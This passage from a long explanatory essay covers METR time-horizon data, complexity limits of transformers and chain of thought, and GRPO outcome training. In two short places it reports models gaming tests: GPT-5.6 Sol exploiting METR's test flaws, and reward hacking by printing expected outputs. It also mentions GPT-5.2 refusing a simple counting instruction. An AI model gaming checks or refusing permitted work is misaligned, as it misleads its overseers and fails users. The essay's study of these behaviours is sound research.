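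For longer and more realistic work, the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that METR expects the model to complete 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these horizons measure task difficulty, and that agents usually take much less time than the experts did.

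The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of METR's early results, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Setting this to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. We can compare this ratio with METR's estimates. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 below come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Zeroshot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. All of them are based on METR's original set of tasks.

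| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |

The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.09, compared with 0.32. METR's estimate for this model is very uncertain (the 95% interval for its 50% horizon runs from under two hours to over twenty), but the ratios for the other two models are also below 0.32. The estimation method doesn't guarantee low ratios. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and the curve can be steep or shallow.

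A low 80% horizon is a problem for anyone who needs reliable work from LLMs, but it counts against the idea that errors compound. If Claude Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of 84 minutes. METR's estimate is more than three times that, so success falls with task length much more slowly than the formula predicts.

The likely explanation is that some tasks suit a model much better than others of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the failure rate were constant, fewer than one in ten of these tasks should come out the same way on all six runs. The number of steps had little to do with which of these tasks GPT-5 could do.

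OpenAI's records of its own research work show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had an estimated success rate of 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A constant error rate would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant error rate would have implied 5% for the longer tasks. This isn't a clean test, because researchers may give the agents only the long tasks that look feasible, which would raise the success rate on those tasks.

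### The latest horizons

METR's measurements have become less reliable as the models have improved. Its second set of tasks, introduced in January 2026, included 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but METR (2026) timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. By March, Ajeya Cotra of METR described the set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

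Cheating also makes a model's horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it counted those runs.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On Ord's model, the failure rate per minute of human work would halve over the same period. LeCun is right that training can't bring this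 rate to zero, but the models aren't doomed if it keeps halving.

Agents do less well on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that extrapolations from METR's horizons overshoot these figures by 41 and 33 times. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Again, task length isn't the main cause. If agents fail at a constant rate and succeed on 46% of three-hour tasks, they should reach 80% success at about 50 minutes, not the 16 estimated for OpenAI.

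The November tasks also included work that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again, but it gets no such message when it designs a useless evaluation. The assumption that errors go uncorrected is therefore much closer to the truth for tasks of this kind.

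## What a fixed number of layers can compute and what written steps add

According to the theory of computation, a transformer that has to answer in a single forward pass probably can't do some quite simple computations on long inputs, but it can get past that limit by writing one token after another. This suggests almost the opposite of LeCun's view that writing this way causes the trouble LLMs have with long answers.

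### One pass has a fixed depth

A model with 60 layers runs all 60 to produce a token, whether the question is about the capital of France or the result of an enormous calculation. Within a layer, the network processes every position in the text at once. But each layer needs the output of the one below it, so the network can do only 60 rounds of work in sequence. A longer question adds work to each round without changing the number of rounds.

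For many problems this doesn't matter. A thousand people can count votes much faster than one, because each can take a pile. But they can't speed up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next.

### Tracking five cups

Put five cups in a row, A B C D E, and swap them by position:

- Swap 1 and 2: B A C D E
- Swap 2 and 3: B C A D E
- Swap 1 and 5: E C A D B

Cup A ends up third. If the first two swaps happen in the other order, it ends up second, so counting how often each swap occurs won't give the answer. Counting would work with two cups, because an even number of swaps always restores the original order. Mathematicians call the general problem "composing permutations of five objects."

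Following the swaps one at a time takes a thousand steps for a thousand swaps, but a team of helpers could finish in ten rounds. In the first round, they would work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, which leaves 500 moves. They would then combine those in pairs, and repeat until one move is left. A million swaps take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows very slowly, but a long enough list of swaps still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out. For four cups or fewer, mathematicians know shortcuts that take the same number of rounds for any number of swaps. Nobody has found such a shortcut for five cups, and most experts think none exists.

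A model that can write down each intermediate order doesn't need a shortcut. It writes BACDE after the first swap, BCADE after the second, and so on. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next swap, so one forward pass can easily compute it, however long the series gets.

### TC⁰, NC¹ and P

Complexity theorists study limits like this with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Three classes of problems matter here, where n is the length of the input:

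- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at any input length. The number of gates may grow like n² or any other polynomial, and some gates report whether most of their inputs are 1, so the circuits can count. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰.
- **NC¹** allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate has at most two inputs. The helpers' method puts the five cups in this class.
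- **P** contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if every step depends on the last.

Each class contains the one before it. Nobody has proved that any of them is larger than the one before.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of fixed depth. Each layer's arithmetic fits into a circuit of fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers does too. They suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which is a problem because parallelism makes training on trillions of tokens practical.

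Their main assumption is that the network stores each intermediate value in a number of bits proportional to log n. For an input of 2,048 tokens, log n is 11, and doubling the input adds one. Some limit on precision is necessary, because a number with unlimited digits could hold the whole input. The exact limit hardly matters, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice. At lower precision, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the number of bits stays constant, as it does in real models, a single pass can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s. Other modelling choices matter more. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the way theorists model layer normalisation,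 a routine rescaling step, can change the results drastically.

David Barrington showed in 1986 that shallow circuits can rewrite any NC¹ problem as a problem about permutations of five objects. Together with the theorem, this means that if a transformer of fixed depth could track five cups at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Experts widely believe the classes are different, but the conclusion that a single pass fails on the cups depends on their being right.

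The limit also applies only to inputs above some length, and that length may be very large. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes a transformer that composes k permutations with log₂ k + 1 layers, so 21 layers could in principle handle about a million. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for other problems in P, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder each time, and a real model could run out of layers on those much sooner.

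He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested trained models on a version of the cup problem in which each move rearranges five objects in one of the 60 ways that an even number of swaps can produce. Without written steps, small transformers tracked about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Doubling the layers therefore multiplied the number of moves by a little under four. Combining moves in pairs would double that number with every added layer, so the models had probably learned some other method.

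### What written steps add

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the result of all its layers becomes an input to the first layer of the next pass, so the number of operations that can build on one another grows with the length of the chain of thought.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this to two problems from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answers directly for problems of every length. But a transformer of fixed width can do the arithmetic with five layers and solve the equations with four if it writes out the working in ordinary notation.

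Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
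| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The failure in the second row again depends on the unproven assumption that certain complexity classes differ. The abilities in the last two rows depend on an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. The proof shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, by writing roughly one token for each step the machine takes.

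Li and colleagues similarly showed that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the next gate's two inputs and computes its output.

They also checked that written steps don't help only by giving the model more information during training. One group of transformers learned to write the order after each permutation. Another group had to predict the same intermediate orders during training but couldn't write them down and read them back. The models that wrote the orders solved the task, but on long series, shallow models in the second group were right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing one of five positions.

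He and colleagues found that the content of the steps matters as well as their number. Four-layer transformers tracked 128 moves perfectly when they wrote out the running result. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about one in 60. Filler gives each layer more positions to work on, but it carries no results from one pass to the next. Models that had also gone through outcome training still depended on their chains, scoring 71% to 80% on 32 moves with them and falling to chance without them.

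### How many steps a problem needs

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum lengths for chains of thought. In their simplified model, each attention head, the part of a layer that fetches information from other positions, reads only one position at a time. Finding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, the median of a list or the middle digit of a product takes a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. For tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, they found that the transformer needs either no written steps or a number that grows in proportion to the input. Tracking five cups needs the growing number, so writing the order after every swap is close to the shortest method possible in this model.

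All three of their examples are in TC⁰, meaning that circuits of fixed depth can solve them. So a problem being in TC⁰ doesn't mean that a trained transformer will solve it in one pass.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) start from a different bottleneck, the amount of information a model can combine to produce one token. They also find that the minimum number of tokens grows in proportion to the size of the input for some problems, such as deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s or whether a path connects two points in a network. Other problems need fewer tokens. If each entry in a list points to another entry, following ten pointers takes about ten tokens however long the list is.

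They then tested two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, on inputs of up to 101 items. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to decide whether 101 digits contained more 1s than 0s, so the minimum doesn't explain most of its token use.

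Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even a small increase in the allowed number of steps, say from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before. Existing results already implied that transformers can solve more problems with n⁹ steps than with n. To narrow the gap, they add meaningless symbols to the input, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If going from n to n^1.01 steps gained nothing, this padding would show that the next small increase also gained nothing, and so on up to n⁹, contradicting the existing results. Unlike the limit on a single pass, this result doesn't depend on an unproven difference between complexity classes.

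### What this does to the architecture claim

The TC⁰ limit applies to a transformer that has to answer without writing out steps first. Merrill and Sabharwal said in 2022 that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as any LLM does when it writes a chain of thought. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve every problem in P. Many planning problems are probably outside P, but if so, no ordinary computer can solve them efficiently either, so the limit isn't specific to transformers.

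These results remove the best mathematical argument that transformers can't support general reasoning. They don't prove that transformers can, and nobody has defined general reasoning as a computational problem. The rest of the architecture claim is about whether training finds the right steps and how much computation they take.

### Whether training finds the steps

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the network's information about positions contains the plan of the entire circuit, and each input length has its own network, which training on text is unlikely to produce.

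Researchers usually taught small transformers to write useful steps by giving them examples of those steps. This is imitation training, and it works here because the training text includes the steps. It doesn't help with a problem that nobody has yet broken into steps.

Training can also fail to find solutions that exist. He and colleagues tried another set of 60 rearrangements for which a shallow circuit can track every move. Without written steps, their transformers still got only a quarter of the long series right. In the original problem, models failed completely when they wrote the result only every second move or less often. Yet four-layer transformers had tracked about 30 moves in a single pass, so they should have been able to combine two.

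Large models have the same trouble. The researchers described the problem in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, as a series of rotations of an object. Even with its full chain of thought, it gave the right final position only 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, would predict 38% after eight. On longer series the model was right at most 7.5% of the time, whereas the tiny transformers trained for the task had handled 128 moves. The wording makes the task harder, since the model has to look up each rotation in a long description, but its architecture doesn't prevent it from tracking more than eight.

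GPT-5.2 sometimes didn't use a method it could probably carry out. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off its internal reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a string one at a time. It often refused or gave a wrong total without counting step by step, although it solved the same problem with reasoning on.

### What fits through a token

The layers work with long lists of numbers, but each pass sends only one token from the top of the stack back to the bottom. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a token carries at most about 17 bits. Later passes can also read the internal results of earlier ones, but each layer can read only what the layer below it produced, so the top layer's results can reach lower layers only through the token.

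Seventeen bits are more than enough to record the order of five cups, which has only 120 possibilities. A calculation that keeps track of a thousand values is harder. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model writes only what changed at each step and looks up the rest when it needs it, so a thousand-step calculation takes about a thousand tokens. The construction by Tomlinson and colleagues limits how much the model can look up at once, so it rewrites its whole memory at every step and needs about a million tokens. Real models probably fall between the two. Some newer designs avoid the bottleneck by feeding the full list of numbers back into the network.

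### Time and memory

The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a chain ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. If a problem needs written steps in proportion to its length, the total work grows at least with the square of that length. The model also has to keep its internal results for the whole chain in memory. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical, even though it would be enough to solve every problem in P.

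An ordinary program can track five cups through a million swaps in well under a second, using a list of five items. Both Amiri and colleagues and Tomlinson and colleagues suggest letting models use tools for such work. An LLM that can run code needs to write only that short program, so the number of tokens it writes no longer depends on the number of swaps.

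## Training on correct outcomes and whether it adds new abilities

Outcome training can reward useful steps that nobody has written down, because it scores only the result. But the model has to produce those steps itself before it can be rewarded for them. Researchers therefore disagree about whether outcome training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

### How GRPO works

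The best-known algorithm for outcome training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. One step of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, sampling each one at random.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
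3. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, which says how well it did compared with the rest of the group.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

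Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. (As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the values depend on which version of the standard deviation a program uses. The other common version gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group are correct. In a group of eight, a single correct attempt gets +2.65, while seven correct attempts get +0.38 each.

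If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group's rewards. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight will contain no correct attempt 92% of the time.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces even the pointless steps in a correct solution, and a good argument with a mistake in the last line becomes less likely. These errors should average out over many attempts, but this is a crude way to find out which steps helped.

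The full GRPO algorithm also limits how much one step can change any token's probability, and it usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. For a group with one success in eight, the division raises total influence from 44% to 66% of that of a group with four successes in eight.

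### From STaR to R1

The basic idea is older than GRPO. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues gave a model a few worked examples and asked it to reason through problems with known answers. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. When the model got a problem wrong, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

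Outcome training can be very close to imitation, as STaR shows. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) writes STaR's loss as the ordinary loss for predicting text, applied to the model's own attempts after a check has removed the wrong ones. GRPO also learns from the wrong attempts, by making them less likely. DeepSeek found in *DeepSeekMath* that GRPO did better than training only on correct attempts, and that fresh attempts from the current model were more useful than attempts collected once at the start.

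STaR needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. GPT-2 was too weak to get started, even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions were also a problem because bad reasoning can pass the check when the model guesses the right answer.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had trained o1 to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

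In January 2025, DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1*. To make the experimental model R1-Zero, it trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without the usual stage of training on human-written solutions, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for using the markers. The checker compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran programs on test cases. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

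R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% before outcome training to 77.9% afterwards. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, the score reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's. R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

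R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek brought back some imitation. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then rewarded it for correct outcomes. Next it trained the model on a selection of the model's own good answers together with other text, and finally rewarded it for both correctness and meeting human preferences. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its scores.

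R1-Zero shows that, after its initial training on text, a transformer can become much better at mathematics without copying worked solutions. But the base model already solved an average of 15.6% of the problems, so it is unclear how much of the later score came from methods it already knew but rarely used.

### Counting success over many attempts

To separate the two explanations, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

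pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. They then work out what share of the possible sets of k attempts contains a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Here is an invented example with two problems:

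| | Base model | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who asks each question once. But with 256 attempts, the base model solves both problems, while the trained model usually solves only one.

*DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, reported a similar result. Outcome training improved the accuracy of the model's most common answer but not its pass@k. The paper concluded that training seemed to raise the probability of correct answers that were already among the model's likely ones, rather than improve its fundamental abilities.

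In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on correct outcomes adds new abilities, using several families of models and problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In nearly every comparison, the trained model solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it when each had tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

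They also followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training with GRPO:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. After that, the model mainly got better at its training problems. The decline in pass@256 also didn't occur with three other algorithms, which left it the same as the base model's or very slightly higher on the new problems.

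A high pass@k could come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the AIME problems that each model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The sample is small, but programming problems showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

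This suggests that outcome training selects among existing abilities. If it had taught the model new methods, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. But the base model could solve 23 of the 30 AIME problems, including every one that the trained model could solve. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical ones, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

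Those 23 problems are 77% of the test. Given many attempts, a base model with 7 billion weights could solve about the same share of the 2024 AIME as the far larger R1-Zero solved on average in one attempt. This shows that even a jump from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't require a new ability, though the two models are too different for it to prove anything about R1-Zero.

DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger model, R1, a method called distillation. The distilled model beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. So in this comparison, imitation training added abilities and outcome training didn't. But R1 had itself learned from outcomes, and it was built on a much larger base model.

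### How far selection goes

There is a mathematical reason to expect selection. Suppose a developer trains a model on a single problem, with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The ideal result of such training has a well-known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0, training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model is right 25% of the time and the factor is 20, the trained model is right 87% of the time, with the same correct solutions in the same proportions as before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), another name for outcome training. Unless new solutions come from somewhere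 else, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains.

If outcome training only reweights answers, it should be possible to get the benefit without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing answers from the base model in a way that favours those with the highest probability as a whole. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power, for example, turns odds of 2 to 1 between two complete answers into odds of 16 to 1. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, which can commit the model to a likely first step that has no good continuation. Their program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep versions to which the model assigns a higher probability. It often did about as well as GRPO on mathematics, programming and science questions, with no checker and no change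 to the weights, and it kept the variety that GRPO loses. However, the method needs much more computation for each answer.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math with rewards unrelated to correctness, some of them random, and its mathematics scores still rose a lot. They attribute the gain mainly to GRPO's limit on changes in probability, which can favour whatever a model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out computer code, which helps it with mathematics, and the training strengthened this habit. Other families of models gained little or nothing from the same rewards.

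This is a good reason to distrust results from Qwen models alone, which make up a large share of the published experiments. But rewards for correct answers still did better than random ones, and also helped models that random ones didn't, so the finding doesn't show that both kinds of reward work the same way.

Some of the early improvement isn't in reasoning. A base model may work out the right number but not present it in the form the checker expects. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a more lenient rule for locating the answer raised the base model's score on every test they used. They attribute part of the gain from short training to better presentation.

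The argument from pass@k also has a weakness. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so the base model could in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts, but reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024, which is a practical number. This is fair for the problems they tested, but if the base model would find a solution only once in a billion attempts, a trained model that finds it reliably has, for practical purposes, a new ability.

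The formula above also treats each problem separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. So training on one problem changes the model's chance of solving others, including some it has never solved.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so neither eight attempts in training nor 256 in a test are likely to include a success. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the twenty-step problem 12% of the time. A group of eight attempts will then usually include a success that GRPO can reward.

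Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether outcome training can add new abilities in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model what each one did. The model then received outcome training on problems that applied one function to the result of another. Afterwards it could handle deeper nesting than it had practised. It didn't gain this ability from outcome training on single functions, or from imitating its own correct solutions to the nested problems. Because the functions were made up, the model couldn't have seen such combinations in its training text. The setting is artificial, but this is about the clearest evidence that outcome training can teach a model something new.

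Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argue in *ProRL* that other experiments stop too early. They trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. To keep the training stable, they penalised drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically updated that copy. The trained model almost always solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, training didn't improve the chance of solving a problem within many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. The starting model had already learned from R1's chains of thought, so the study shows that outcome training can extend the abilities of a reasoning model, but is weaker evidence about an ordinary base model.

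Wen and colleagues (2025) question the measure. They counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, with another LLM judging the reasoning. By this count, a model trained on outcomes stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even with many attempts. They think many of the successes the base model reached only after many attempts were right answers with faulty reasoning. This conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found when they read the solutions themselves. But Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few problems, and an LLM judge makes mistakes, so neither check is conclusive.

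Chen and colleagues propose a reason why pass@256 can fall even while a model gains abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's attempts less varied, which may reduce its chances on other problems. Ordinary outcome training goes mostly to problems like this. When the researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the share of problems it solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

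They then followed the problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but later it could no longer solve a larger number of problems it had once solved. Some of the new successes could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would have had no learning signal from these groups, because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves zero when every attempt fails. The team instead used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the mean, so training made each failed attempt less likely and shifted probability towards responses the model hadn't tried.

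The training method based on this idea had more modest results. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53% to 63%, which is three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's. So the method is good at preventing losses, but the evidence that it adds abilities comes mainly from one small test.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a controlled study by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (December 2025), helps to explain why the experiments disagree. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Outcome training raised success over many attempts only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. Training on problems it had already mastered only made it more consistent,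 and problems far too hard for it produced no successes to learn from. The models could apply a method to a different kind of story only if their initial training had included at least a few examples of that kind. For the same amount of computation, mid-training (imitation training on material closer to the target problems) followed by outcome training often did better than outcome training alone.

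This fits most of the results. In one of the standard mathematics tests that Yue and colleagues used, the base model solved 96% of the problems within 256 attempts, which left almost no room for new abilities. The studies that found new abilities mostly gave their models harder problems that were still within reach, or more time.

Scale could matter too. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, with about 460,000 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. R1-Zero made more than ten times as many attempts, and by the end it could write up to 65,536 tokens in each. Chen and colleagues say their findings still need testing on larger models and more varied problems. A limit found in a model with 7 billion weights may not hold for the much larger models that companies now train.

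### Tasks without a good check

For work that no program can check, such as essays, developers can train a second network to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as rewards. But the model then learns to produce answers that score well, even when the scores are wrong. This is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek avoided such networks for R1-Zero because of it. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek did use them to reward qualities like helpfulness, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on preferences could lead to reward hacking, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

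Rule-based checkers also have gaps. A program can pass a weak set of tests by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. It gets the same reward of 1 as a real solution, so GRPO makes the model more likely to repeat the trick. Strong models still use tricks like this. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, exploited flaws in METR's tests.

Rewarding each step of the reasoning requires someone to judge the steps, and those judgments can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* notes that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of solutions in which trained annotators marked every step.

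### Correct answers from reasoning that doesn't matter

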